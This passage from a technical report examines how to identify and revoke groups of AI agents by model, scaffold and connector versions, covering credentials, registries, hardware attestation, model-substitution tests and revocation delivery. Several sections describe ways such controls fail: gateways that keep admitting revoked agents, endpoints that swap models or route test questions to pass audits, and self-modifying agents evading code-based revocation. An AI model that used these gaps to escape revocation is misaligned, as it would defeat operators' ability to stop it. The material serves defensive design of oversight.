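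A list of every model an agent may call would close most of this gap. The scaffold's logs would show which models it did call, but that matters more to investigators than to someone giving an emergency order. The list is less useful when a routing service chooses among dozens of models for each request, because nearly every order against a model would then apply to the agent. In that case, it would be better for the routing service to drop the faulty model and leave the agents' credentials alone.

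### In the credential or in a registry

An issuer can put all these fields in the credential, or it can grant a short credential that contains little more than an identifier and keep the other fields in a registry, a database of the agents it has admitted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes a registry that records each agent's owner, operator, issuer, creation time, model, runtime, and permitted tools and memory stores, as well as who controls its system prompt and whether it may create sub-agents.

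With a registry, a responder can search for S 1.8 with T 3.1, see that revoking that combination would stop 20,000 agents, and reconsider before ordering it. If the order goes ahead, the issuer withdraws the matching credentials, and verifiers only need to learn which identifiers are no longer valid. If the fields are only in the credentials, nobody may know the number in advance, because each verifier applies the rule to agents as they arrive. But embedded fields help in an emergency because a verifier that already has the rule can apply it without contacting the issuer, even if the issuer's systems are down.

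Embedded fields also become stale. A token names the same model until it expires, even if the operator has since upgraded the agent. Renewal can prolong the error if the issuer relies on stored data. Suppose an agent renews its one-hour access token with a refresh token that lasts 30 days. If the operator changes the model on day 2, the agent may present the old model's name for another 28 days. A revocation order against the new model would miss the agent, and an order against the old model would stop it by mistake. McGuinness requires fresh evidence after a change of main model, but concedes that the server granting the tokens can't detect when a platform skips this step. The draft therefore recommends short-lived tokens where services rely on the model's name, and fresh evidence at each renewal.

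An issuer can correct a registry entry in one place as soon as the agent changes. But if the operator forgets to report the change, the entry can stay wrong indefinitely, whereas a stale token eventually expires. The registry therefore needs a rule that an agent must reapply after certain changes. *Authorization Architectures* treats drift in an agent's set of tools as one reason to approve it again.

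The size of the token matters for agents with many connectors, because an agent typically sends its token in a header with every request. If each connector's name and version takes 100 bytes, 60 connectors take 6,000 bytes, and the text encoding that tokens commonly use increases this by a third to 8,000. By default, many web servers reject headers much longer than that. The issuer could replace the list with a single digest, but a verifier couldn't then tell whether T 3.1 was on the list.

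A registry can also keep past values of an agent's attributes. Suppose engineers find on Friday that a model build used from Monday to Wednesday had been writing false supplier addresses into memory. Every agent has since moved to another build and has a new credential, so a search of current credentials finds none of the agents that used the faulty one. A registry with dated entries would still show which agents had used that build, so the operators could check what those agents had written.

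The registry seems the better place for detailed fields, mainly because it lets responders count the agents before they act. The credential should contain what a verifier needs even when it can't reach the issuer: the instance, the issuer, the dates, where to check the status, and how to stop the agent safely. The OAuth draft allows much the same division. The authorisation server, which grants the tokens, receives all the evidence about the agent and passes on to each service only what local policy requires.

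The drawback is that several issuers may hold records on the purchasing agent, and a revocation order may have to reach each one's registry. Searching those registries works only if the issuers use the same names. McGuinness leaves a common list of model identifiers out of the draft, so the parties have to agree on names among themselves. If one issuer writes "M 4.2" and another writes "m42-sept", someone has to translate the order before it can take effect.

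### What detailed fields give away

Detailed credentials can make an agent easy to track. McGuinness warns that anyone who receives an agent's instance identifier can link all the requests made under it for as long as the instance exists, and recommends that an instance last no longer than its task or session. More broadly, the traceability that auditors need also lets others follow an agent across services and profile its user, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity.

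Removing the identifier doesn't solve this if the other fields remain. Of the 20,000 agents with S 1.8 and T 3.1, 16,000 run on M 4.2. Suppose one in 8 of those has the purchasing agent's exact build, one in 20 its payment connector, and one in 15 its hosting region. If these features are independent, about seven agents share all three (16,000 ÷ (8 × 20 × 15)), and one more detail could single out the purchasing agent. In practice the group may be larger, because a company tends to set up its agents alike, which makes the features related. But several agents in the group may then belong to the same retailer, so a supplier could still recognise the customer.

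The fields also help attackers. A supplier's website that sees "T 3.1" in a credential can look up the known flaws in that version and send the agent a page or message that exploits them. According to McGuinness, the model and platform fields also reveal how quickly the platform upgrades, from which an attacker could estimate how long a flaw will go unfixed.

A digest doesn't fully hide a system prompt, because anyone who guesses the prompt can compute its digest and check it against the recorded one. Many companies probably use a vendor's published template with few changes, which makes guessing easier. Adding a different random value to each agent's prompt before computing the digest would prevent this, but agents with the same prompt would then have different digests, so a group order couldn't be matched to them. An issuer can instead compute the digests with one secret key for all its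 agents. Identical prompts then have identical digests within that issuer's records, and outsiders can't test their guesses.

The usual response to these problems is selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal some fields of a credential and withhold the rest. In one common design, the issuer adds a random value to each field, computes a digest of each result and signs the list of digests. The agent gives the mail service the signed list, plus the contents and random values of only the fields the service needs. The service recomputes these digests and checks that they are on the list. It can then trust the fields it sees and can't guess the others. However, the signed list is the same each time, so two services that compare records can tell they dealt with the same agent. The issuer can prevent this by giving the agent a batch of credentials and having it use each one once.

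Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can hide more. Otsuka and colleagues note that they can also prevent verifiers from linking an agent's separate visits. South gives the example of an agent that proves it may access medical data without revealing its underlying identity, but says that combining such techniques with existing identity standards and regulation is a significant challenge.

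Under a group order, the purchasing agent's neighbours could prove the statement "this agent does not have both S 1.8 and T 3.1". The mail service would learn nothing about an agent's software except that the order doesn't cover it. It would have to refuse any agent that gave no proof, since otherwise a faulty agent could keep its access by staying silent. There would also have to be a limit on how many such questions the service could ask, because the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can tell up to about a million (2²⁰) agents apart.

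Much of this is unnecessary if the issuer applies the rule in its own registry, because it then tells a service only whether the credential is still valid. The issuer can also give the agent a different identifier for each service and keep a private record of which identifiers belong together. Services then can't use the identifiers to match their records of the agent, but the issuer can still link complaints about it. The registry becomes a valuable target for attackers because it holds the information withheld from services in one place.

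### What current proposals record

South comes close to naming the most important fields. The paper says an agent's identity needs information about its underlying model, version and capabilities, and suggests adding agent_model, agent_provider and agent_version to its token. These are examples, and an issuer would have to decide whether agent_version refers to the scaffold, the prompt or the whole package. The paper also favours tokens that name the user and the agent separately, so a service can stop the agent without locking out the user.

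The McGuinness draft defines its fields more precisely. It requires the instance identifier, but the platform, the main model and the evidence about the runtime environment are optional, as is the version within the model field. A token can therefore comply with the draft without recording which model version the agent runs. The draft's example of a platform value contains the product and its major version, which would not have distinguished the faulty releases of Claude Code from the repaired one. The draft leaves tools and capabilities to other specifications.

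This is an individual proposal, and it expires in January 2027 unless its author renews it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is more established, since an IETF working group has adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. It applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocols. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed an early version, in which the issuing software checks properties of the running process before granting an identity. One such property is the digest of its container image (the packaged software it starts from). They object that this authenticates the container an agent runs in, but not the model weights or system prompt that determine what the agent does. Such a credential would help a group revocation order target agents with a bad container image, but not those with a bad model update.

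Two other proposals focus on the model or its abilities. Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, a draft that was due to expire in August 2026, specifies signed claims about the integrity of the model's parameters, the origin of its training data and limits on the data it may use. These claims could distinguish one model build from another, but identifying agents with a faulty connector would require different claims. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example credential that certifies how well an agent plans and uses tools. It records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on a named version of a benchmark, along with a digest of the dataset, but not which model or scaffold achieved the score.

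A software bill of materials lists the components of a software package and their versions. Bills made for AI systems also list models and datasets. Otsuka and colleagues describe related tools, SLSA and Sigstore, which people can use to create verifiable records of how a model was trained, fine-tuned and deployed. A bill of materials describes a product, not a running copy, so it doesn't list the operator or the parent agent. But it can keep the credential short, because the credential can record the scaffold's version without listing the scaffold's components. If a small library in the scaffold has a flaw, responders can look up which scaffold versions contain it and name those versions in the revocation order.

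| Proposal | Useful fields | Missing fields, besides safeguards and stopping behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| South | Model, provider, version; separate entries for user and agent | Prompt digest, connector versions, fallback models |
| McGuinness | Instance, platform, main model, runtime, chain of parent agents | Prompt digest, connectors, fallback models, separate operator |
| Kasselman and colleagues, early version | Running process and its host, owner | Model build, prompt digest |
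| *AgentDID*, example credential | Issuer's assessment of abilities | Model build, scaffold, connectors |
| *Authorization Architectures*, registry | Owner, operator, issuer, creation time, model and runtime, permitted tools, memory stores | Connector versions, fallback models, prompt digest |
| Software bill of materials | Components and versions | Instance, operator, parent agent, issue time |

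None of these lists has a field for the safeguards around the model or for whether stopping the agent abruptly is dangerous. These proposals mainly help a service decide whether to admit an agent and work out afterwards who acted, and neither task requires stopping thousands of agents at once.

An issuer could add the missing fields now, but that alone would achieve little. McGuinness, for instance, requires servers to ignore any entry inside the model field that they don't recognise, unless a further specification defines it. If an issuer put "safeguards G 7" there, a server that didn't recognise safeguard versions would discard the entry and grant the token as usual. A later order to stop agents with G 7 would match nothing at that server, and those agents would keep running.

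## How can anyone check that the recorded attributes are true?

A credential can have every field filled in and still describe the wrong software. The issuer's signature shows that the issuer wrote the fields and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the operator told the issuer the truth or reported every later change.

### Four kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence that an issuer might ask for, from weakest to strongest.

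| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's statement | The operator | What the operator believes, or wants others to believe | Whether any of it is true |
| Signed software build | The developer of the scaffold or connector | That a package with this digest came from this developer | Whether the agent is running that package |
| Signature on each session | The company that runs the model | Which build the company recorded for that session | The scaffold, the connectors and any later session |
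| Hardware attestation | The processor, with a key that its maker has certified | Which software the machine started | Remote services, and anything the software loads later |

An operator's statement is easy to obtain but unverified, and for some fields, such as the memory stores, it may be all an issuer can get. Developers' descriptions of their models have the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training data and intended use, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one the card describes.

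To sign a build, the developer of S 1.8 computes a digest of the finished package and signs the digest. The operator can then confirm that a download is genuine. But the operator can still run a different package, so the signature is most useful when other evidence shows what is running.

A session signature ranks higher because it describes something that happened. The provider would sign a record of the exact build that answered, the time, and the identifier of the agent that asked. Without the identifier, an operator could present one agent's record as another's. The record would show which build was used even if a general model name had moved to a new build without the operator noticing. It still depends on the provider's own bookkeeping, and the provider usually can't see which scaffold or connectors the agent uses.

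### One attestation exchange

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run a model server inside one. Suppose the retailer's identity service checks whether such a server runs model M 4.2 before writing that into any credentials.

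1. The provider publishes the program that runs the model, together with the operating-system files that start it. Anyone can now calculate the digest that these files should produce.
2. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor measures, meaning that it computes a digest of, the core of the operating system, its start-up files and its start-up options.
3. A program in the start-up files checks the rest of the disk against an expected digest. That digest is among the start-up options, so anyone who changes the disk and its expected digest together also changes the processor's measurement.
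4. The model-running program computes a hash of the weights and compares it with the hash that belongs to the name M 4.2.
5. The same program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected machine.
6. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a digest of the public key. It signs with a key specific to that chip, which the chip's maker has certified.
7. The identity service checks the maker's certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with the one it calculated from the published files. It then checks that the server at the other end of its connection holds the private key that matches the report.

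Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so the design also needs a graphics processor with its own protected mode and an encrypted channel to it. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at once, the server produced 943 tokens (word fragments) a second with protection and 971 without, a slowdown of about 3%. With a single request, the slowdown was about 15%.

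This exchange replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the chip's maker. It works best for models with published weights, because anyone can compute the right hash. If M 4.2 is proprietary, outsiders can only confirm that the name always refers to the same weights. That is nearly as good for a group order, which has to reach every agent on the same build, whatever the build contains.

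The purchasing agent runs on a different machine from the model. If its operator attests that machine, the measurement can show that S 1.8 is running and perhaps which address it calls for its model, but not which model answers there. The provider, or a reseller in between, could send back text from something else. To rule this out, the model server would have to produce its own attestation, and the scaffold would have to check it before sending any work.

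A correct hash of the weights also doesn't cover what the model reads afterwards. The system prompt, a supplier's email or an entry in shared memory can change what the agent does without changing the hash. The software could also report a digest of its prompt template, but nobody can measure an email before it arrives. Attestation doesn't show that the software is any good, either. But it would have confirmed that a Claude Code agent was running the exact version with the idle-session bug, which a responder would have needed to know.

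### Telling models apart by their answers

If a provider offers no attestation, an outsider can only send prompts and study the answers. Comparing them word for word with those from a known copy of the model doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling turned off, and the answers never matched exactly.

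Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers. They gave the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test, then calculated

D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two answers from the service, E is the average over many such pairs, and k is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If one model produced all the answers, pairs from different sources agree as often as pairs from the same source, so D is close to zero. The test raises an alarm when D is larger than 95% of the values that chance would produce.

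With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected models altered by watermarking or quantisation in a median of 77.4% of trials. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. A harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, detected every swap between different models except swaps within the Llama family, of which it detected about three quarters. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11 because their answers differed from those of the published weights. Quantisation or a software bug could cause this difference as easily as a different model could.

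Cai and colleagues got much weaker results against quantised models. The same test caught fewer than 20% of substitutions for smaller models. It did better for larger ones, but when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantised version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions apart by their text scored around 50%, no better than chance. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token are more revealing, but few providers disclose enough of them, and the auditor needs a copy of the weights for comparison.

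Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured the error rates of two tests on six endpoints they built. Three endpoints served the model they claimed to serve, and three served another. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that compares answers to chosen questions with a database of known models, wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. Zhang and colleagues had already used LLMmap on 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, of which 11 failed. They modelled the dishonest test endpoints on the substitutions that those results suggested. They caution that an endpoint that passes may later serve a different model.

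Even LLMmap's low error rates produce many false alarms when most records are true. Suppose an issuer tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 20 serve the wrong model. The test would catch 19 of them but also flag about 29 that serve the right model (3% of 980). A failed test is therefore a good reason to ask for better evidence before withdrawing a credential.

A newer method costs far less. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at this and have favourites, which differ from one model to another. The test puts five such questions 50 times each and calculates for each question a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were the same. It then combines the five p-values:

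T = average of tan[π(½ − p)], combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This formula heavily weights any one question that separates the models. If four questions show no evidence of a difference (p = 0.5) and the fifth gives p = 0.0001, then T is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005, still far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Miao and colleagues tried this on all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models, including close relatives such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For the four claimed models they studied in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of those models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so an issuer could check an endpoint daily for a year for less than $18.

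However, the test can reject a genuine model because of its settings. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or a long text to read first, the test rejected it every time. Agents nearly always have a system prompt, so an issuer would have to test the bare model endpoint instead of the agent. They also leave open what to do about a service that recognises the test questions and sends only those to the right model.

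### Agents that change their own code

Some agents edit their own scaffold, test the new version and switch to it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, by Zhu and Wang (2026), explains why a digest of the code is then not enough to identify an agent. An operator can install the same code twice, or restore it after someone has revoked it, so one digest can belong to several agents with different histories. Zhu and Wang give each new version of a running agent a generation number that nobody can reuse, and record which generation that version came from.

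Suppose the purchasing agent is in generation 7 and then changes as follows.

| Generation | How it arose | Code | Line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Running at the start | A | 7 |
| 8 | Fork of 7 | B | 7, 8 |
| 9 | Fork of 7 | C | 7, 9 |
| 10 | Rollback of 8 to the earlier code | A | 7, 8, 10 |

An attacker hijacked generation 8 and planted false supplier addresses in its memory, which generation 10 inherited. An order against code B stops no agents, because generation 8 is no longer running. An order against code A stops generation 10 and every other agent running code A, at this retailer or elsewhere. An order against generation 8 and its descendants stops generation 10 and leaves generation 9 working.

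In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each generation's record contains its whole line of descent, and a central ledger keeps a list of revoked ancestors. A service checks with the ledger before it carries out an action, and the ledger rejects the action if any ancestor is on the list. This also blocks a descendant that was offline when the revocation was issued, because the check happens at its next request.

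Forks can also multiply permissions. If generation 7 may spend 100 units and both its children inherit that permission, together they can spend 200, even though each child stays within the limit. The protocol makes the children share whatever the parent has not yet spent. A rollback doesn't restore money already spent or a revoked permission.

The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, under two ways of running it. But it doesn't authenticate callers or check real digital signatures, so these results support the ledger's logic but don't show that its entries are true. The guarantees also assume that every protected action goes through a service that consults the ledger.

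### Checking again after a change

An issuer needs fresh evidence after any material change. For group orders, that means a change to any field an order might name. Zhu and Wang's prototype uses a list of eight items, including digests of the code, the memory policy, the agent's skills and the route to its model. The route's digest would presumably stay the same if the provider replaced the model build behind a general name, so the issuer would still need the provider to report it.

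When the purchasing agent moves from S 1.8 to S 1.9, the operator can start the new version without access to mail or payments. The new version's machine produces an attestation, and the issuer compares its measurement with the build that the scaffold's developer signed. If they match, the issuer grants a new credential and withdraws the old one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions running and paying invoices. Zhu and Wang also require approval from someone the proposer of the change doesn't control, so that a new version can't approve itself through a renamed copy.

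Many issuers would probably recheck on a schedule instead, which leaves records out of date just after an update. Suppose a provider moves all its customers to a new build at noon, and the issuer rechecks each agent once every 24 hours, at times spread evenly over the day. By six in the evening, only a quarter of the records show the new build. An order to revoke agents running that build would miss the other three quarters, just when a fault in it is most likely to be discovered.

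A monthly average would hide this. If the provider changes builds every 30 days, each record is out of date for 12 of every 720 hours on average, so the issuer could truthfully report that over 98% of its records are correct. It would be better for the provider to announce the change and the issuer to mark the model field as undetermined on every affected record until new evidence arrives. Responders can then decide what to do with those agents, as they would with a blank field.

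### Agents that no issuer can reach

Anyone who has downloaded a model's openly released weights can run them on a private machine without involving an issuer. The developer can publish a corrected version or a warning but can't recall the copies. If the operator of such an agent applies for a credential, the model is easy to identify because its hash is public, but this doesn't help with operators who never apply.

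An agent without a credential loses access only to services that require one. Each supplier that starts to require credentials gives more operators a reason to apply. Coverage today is probably low, given the finding that only about a fifth of organisations treat agents as independent identities, though that figure is a share of organisations, not agents. The number of agents covered is even less certain because one credential may stand for many running copies. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can enforce one identity per copy without tying the identity to hardware.

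Missing credentials and false records reduce an order's reach together:

share of faulty agents reached = share with credentials × share of those whose records are right

The 20,000 faulty agents send purchase orders twice because they have both scaffold S 1.8 and connector T 3.1. Suppose 70% of them (14,000) have credentials, and the scaffold and connector fields are each right in 90% of records, with errors in one unrelated to errors in the other. Both fields are then right in 81% of records (0.9 × 0.9), so the revocation order reaches 11,340 of the faulty agents, or about 57%. It misses the other 8,660, of which 6,000 have no credential and 2,660 have an error in at least one field.

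The next table shows the share of faulty agents that a revocation order reaches for other values, assuming that every service that checks credentials receives the order.

| Share with credentials | 60% of records right | 81% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 41% | 48% |
| 70% | 42% | 57% | 67% |
| 95% | 57% | 77% | 90% |

Better evidence can't make up for low coverage. If half the agents were outside the system, even perfect records would leave half of the faulty ones running.

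The accuracy of the records should be measured among faulty agents, where it may be much lower than among all agents. An operator who neglects updates is more likely both to run a faulty version and to leave old entries in the registry, and anyone who deliberately misuses an agent has a reason to misreport it. If 95% of a million records are right, 50,000 are wrong, and 8,000 of those could belong to the 20,000 faulty agents. The records would then be right for only 60% of the agents that a revocation order is meant to cover. An issuer can estimate this figure by demanding stronger evidence from a random sample of agents that have been in incidents. If 40 of 400 records are false, the error rate among such agents is about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points.

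A broader rule depends on fewer fields. An order against connector T 3.1 alone depends only on the connector field being right, so it would reach 12,600 of the faulty agents, 1,260 more than the narrower order would. But 60,000 agents use that connector, and the order would also stop about 25,200 that don't have the fault.

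## How does a group order reach every agent, and how is it lifted?

Once an issuer decides to stop the agents that combine scaffold S 1.8 with mail connector T 3.1, the services those agents use must refuse them. The issuer can make this happen by listing, matching or non-renewal. In listing, the issuer looks up every credential that fits the revocation rule and publishes which ones are no longer valid. In matching, the issuer sends the rule itself to the verifiers, which refuse any credential that fits it. In non-renewal, which works only with short-lived credentials, the issuer stops renewing those that fit the rule and waits for them to expire.

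### Listing, matching and non-renewal

Listing requires a registry that the issuer can search by attribute. Each credential has a numbered position on a status list, and the issuer changes the value at the position of every matching credential. At one bit per credential, a list covering a million agents takes up 125 kB before compression. If an order covers 20,000 of them at random positions, compression can shrink the list to about 18 kB. If 10,000 verifiers each downloaded the compressed list every five minutes, the issuer would send only 0.6 MB a second in total. Marking suspension separately from revocation takes a second bit per credential, which doubles the uncompressed size.

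Verifiers usually keep a copy of the list to avoid fetching it for every request. A verifier that refreshes its copy every 15 minutes may accept a suspended credential for up to 15 minutes, or 7.5 minutes on average. It could ask the issuer about every request instead, but then no agent could work while the issuer's systems were down. The list also covers only the credentials that existed when the issuer ran the search. If an operator enrols another agent with S 1.8 and T 3.1 a minute later, the list won't include it, so the issuer has to apply the rule to new applications too.

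Matching credentials against a rule avoids the search. The rule takes up a few hundred bytes, and it also covers agents that enrol later or hold credentials from another issuer. However, every verifier must be able to read the scaffold and connector fields, which an agent may have withheld for privacy. A verifier that reports no matches may have no faulty agents among its customers, or it may write the connector's name differently. The issuer can find out which by presenting a dummy credential that fits the rule and seeing whether the verifier refuses it.

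Non-renewal needs nothing new from verifiers, which should already be checking expiry dates. Its speed depends on how long credentials last. If they last for a time L and their expiry times are evenly spread, then

share still valid after time t = 1 − t/L

If tokens last one hour, half are still valid after 30 minutes and a quarter after 45. The 20,000 faulty agents would keep working for half an hour on average, or 10,000 agent-hours in total. Five-minute tokens would cut this to about 830 agent-hours. But a million agents would then need 3,333 renewals a second instead of 278, and a five-minute outage at the issuer would stop every agent.

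Expiry times may not be evenly spread, either. The purchasing agent's credential runs from 08:00 to 20:00. If the retailer starts all its agents at 08:00, an order at 09:00 that relies on not renewing credentials would leave them all valid for another eleven hours.

| | Listing | Matching | Non-renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer needs | A searchable registry with correct fields | A channel to every verifier | Correct fields at each renewal |
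| What verifiers need | A recent copy of the list | Readable fields and software that applies the rule | A correct clock |
| When the last agent stops | When the last verifier refreshes its copy | When the last verifier receives the rule | When the last credential expires |
| Faulty agents it misses | Those with wrong registry entries, and new ones | Those with blank, hidden or outdated fields | Those with wrong fields at renewal |
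| If the issuer goes offline | Verifiers use an old list or refuse everyone | Verifiers that have the rule keep applying it | Every agent stops as its credential expires |

An issuer can combine these. It might send the rule to the few services where an agent can do the most damage, such as banks, and publish a list for the rest. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if either method fails, because a verifier that never receives the order will still refuse a credential after it expires.

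### What the existing standards can name

Token Status List, an IETF specification, supports listing. Each token contains the address of a signed list and its own position on that list. The value at that position can mark the token as valid, invalid or suspended. The list cannot express a group such as "S 1.8 with T 3.1", so the issuer has to find the matching tokens first. The W3C's Bitstring Status List has the same limit.

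The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework carries messages about security events from one organisation to another. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines specific events, such as the end of a session. The sender can push each event to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for new ones. An event can apply to a user, device, session, application, customer organisation or group, or a combination of these. This comes closer to revoking by attribute, but none of these categories is a model or scaffold version. Two companies could agree to treat the agents with S 1.8 and T 3.1 as a group, but the receiver would still need to know which agents belonged to it. They could also define their own event type, but only receivers programmed to handle it would act on it.

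Global Token Revocation is a draft that lets one system ask another to revoke all of an account's tokens. Stopping 20,000 agents with separate accounts would take 20,000 requests. If a platform runs all its agents under a single account, one request would stop the healthy agents along with the faulty ones. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the draft distinguishes a successful request from a completed revocation and includes an optional notice of completion. That notice covers only what happens at the issuer, so some services may still accept the tokens after it is sent.

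| Standard | What an order can name | What an issuer must do to stop S 1.8 with T 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token Status List | One credential, by its position | Find the credentials and change each value |
| Shared Signals Framework with CAEP | A session, user, device, application, organisation or group | Define a group and share its membership, or send an event for each agent |
| Global Token Revocation | One account | Send a request for each account |

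With any of these standards, the issuer generally has to turn the attribute into a list of credentials, accounts or group members before verifiers can act on the order. To match agents directly by model or scaffold, issuers and verifiers would need to agree on a format for the rule and on names for the versions.

### Revocation by token type at GitHub

GitHub, which hosts software projects, already lets administrators revoke credentials as a group by one recorded attribute, their type. Its emergency controls used to withdraw all of a user's credentials at once. In August 2026, GitHub announced in *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* that administrators could withdraw a single type across a whole enterprise. For example, they can cancel every personal access token while SSH keys (another way of logging in) keep working.

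GitHub created these tokens itself, so it knows each one's type without relying on anyone else. It couldn't be as sure which model is behind an agent that presents a token.

Administrators can remove a credential's authorisation to reach resources behind the company's single sign-on, which leaves the credential working elsewhere. If the company itself manages its users' accounts, they can also delete the credential. According to GitHub, neither action affects deploy keys, the tokens of installed GitHub Apps or the built-in token for automated jobs. A coding agent may well use one of these, so an enterprise could delete every user token and still have agents changing its code. To stop an agent that works through an installed app, an administrator has to suspend or uninstall the app, which amounts to an order against a connector.

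Credentials created from other credentials cause another problem. Deleting a personal access token also deletes any deploy key created with it, but not deploy keys created through the website.

Deletion also takes time, because GitHub works through an enterprise's members in batches. GitHub advises waiting until it has finished before creating replacements, since it may delete those too. A revocation rule based on token type covers replacements as well as originals, but a rule that named scaffold S 1.8 would let an agent with the repaired S 1.9 back in at once. GitHub warns that bulk action against all members is likely to break automated processes, and that restoring the original state could take months of work.

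### Where the time goes

To see how much each delay matters, suppose the mail service slows down at 09:00 and the 20,000 agents with S 1.8 and T 3.1 start sending duplicate purchase orders. Each agent sends one duplicate every two hours on average, so together they send 10,000 an hour. Verifiers refresh their status lists every 15 minutes, at evenly staggered times.

| Time | Event | Duplicates since the previous event |
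|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The mail service slows down | – |
| 10:30 | Engineers identify the faulty combination | 15,000 |
| 11:15 | The issuer approves a suspension and publishes the list | 7,500 |
| 11:30 | The last verifier refreshes its copy | 1,250 |

About 95% of the duplicates occur before the issuer publishes anything. Instant delivery would prevent at most 1,250 of them, while cutting the decision time from 45 minutes to five would prevent about 6,700.

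Many organisations have no way to decide that quickly. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent that pays a supplier twice does so with a real login, so to security software it looks like an authorised user doing an authorised task. The article cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 11% said their organisation blocks a straying agent automatically, while 38% leave the decision to a person and 24% only record the event. The survey is about stopping one agent, and people would probably hesitate longer before stopping 20,000.

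Operators can make some of these decisions before an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends writing a control policy with intended responses to defined scenarios, and building the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Such a policy might allow software to suspend agents with the same scaffold and connector for 30 minutes once duplicate orders pass a set rate, and require a person to approve a longer suspension. Operators can also prepare the groups in advance. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT staff to inventory their agents and divide them into smaller groups that their cloud platform can already control.

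### When a delivered order changes nothing

Many agents call tools through a gateway, a service that checks their permissions and may cache them. If a revocation order doesn't reach the cache, the gateway keeps admitting the agent.

Liu and colleagues tested this with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed orders on to four of the gateways. Keycloak, an open-source access-management server, sent both receivers a signed message that a session had ended. The researchers then made 225 calls, each of which would write a file or a database row if a gateway let it through. When every connection worked, the gateways refused all 225.

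The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged the message and stored it, so from the sender's side delivery had succeeded. But the four gateways admitted all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. This happened in each of 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call again. The researchers chose to assign 112 of the 225 calls to these gateways, so that proportion doesn't indicate how often such failures occur in practice.

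They also tested this with a live agent, which could choose its next step after each result, and withdrew its permission just after its first tool call. With the order fully enforced, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the broken connection, it made 344 more calls, all of which got through, and 145 of them changed a file or database. The agent evidently gave up sooner when the gateways refused its calls. This test used one fairly weak model on ten tasks, most of which it failed to complete, so the ratio between the two counts may not hold for other agents.

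Polling might not have repaired the fault, because once a receiver acknowledges a pushed message, the sender stops treating it as pending and won't return it in response to a later request for pending messages. The sender needs to notice that a gateway hasn't confirmed the order and then reach it by a separate path. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 gateways, with 20% suppression of the normal channel, adding such a repair path cut the outdated calls admitted per gateway to 0.9. When the gateways instead read a central log at intervals, each admitted about 50. At 50% suppression, the repair path still let through few outdated calls, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 set in advance.

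Under one proposed rule, a revocation is complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed that it is refusing the credential, and a separate check of the files and databases shows that nothing got through during a set period. The rule was compared with simpler ones in eight constructed cases, only one of which was truly complete. A rule that relied on the receiver having stored the message wrongly declared completion in seven cases, and one that relied on the gateways' confirmations did so in five. The proposed rule still can't cover a gateway that is missing from the list.

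The experiments withdrew one permission at a time. If eight gateways each confirmed 20,000 credentials separately, the issuer would have to record 160,000 confirmations. Liu and colleagues' software took 3.8 seconds to store 1,024 confirmations, so at that rate 160,000 would take about ten minutes. With a status list, each gateway could instead confirm which version of the list it was using, and the issuer would record only eight confirmations.

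### Sub-agents and work already in progress

Before the suspension at 11:15, the purchasing agent reserved 40 chairs with a supplier and queued a message in the supplier's system to confirm the purchase. The operator cancels the task, the issuer suspends the agent's credential, and the program exits. But the supplier's system has already accepted the message and can still complete the purchase.

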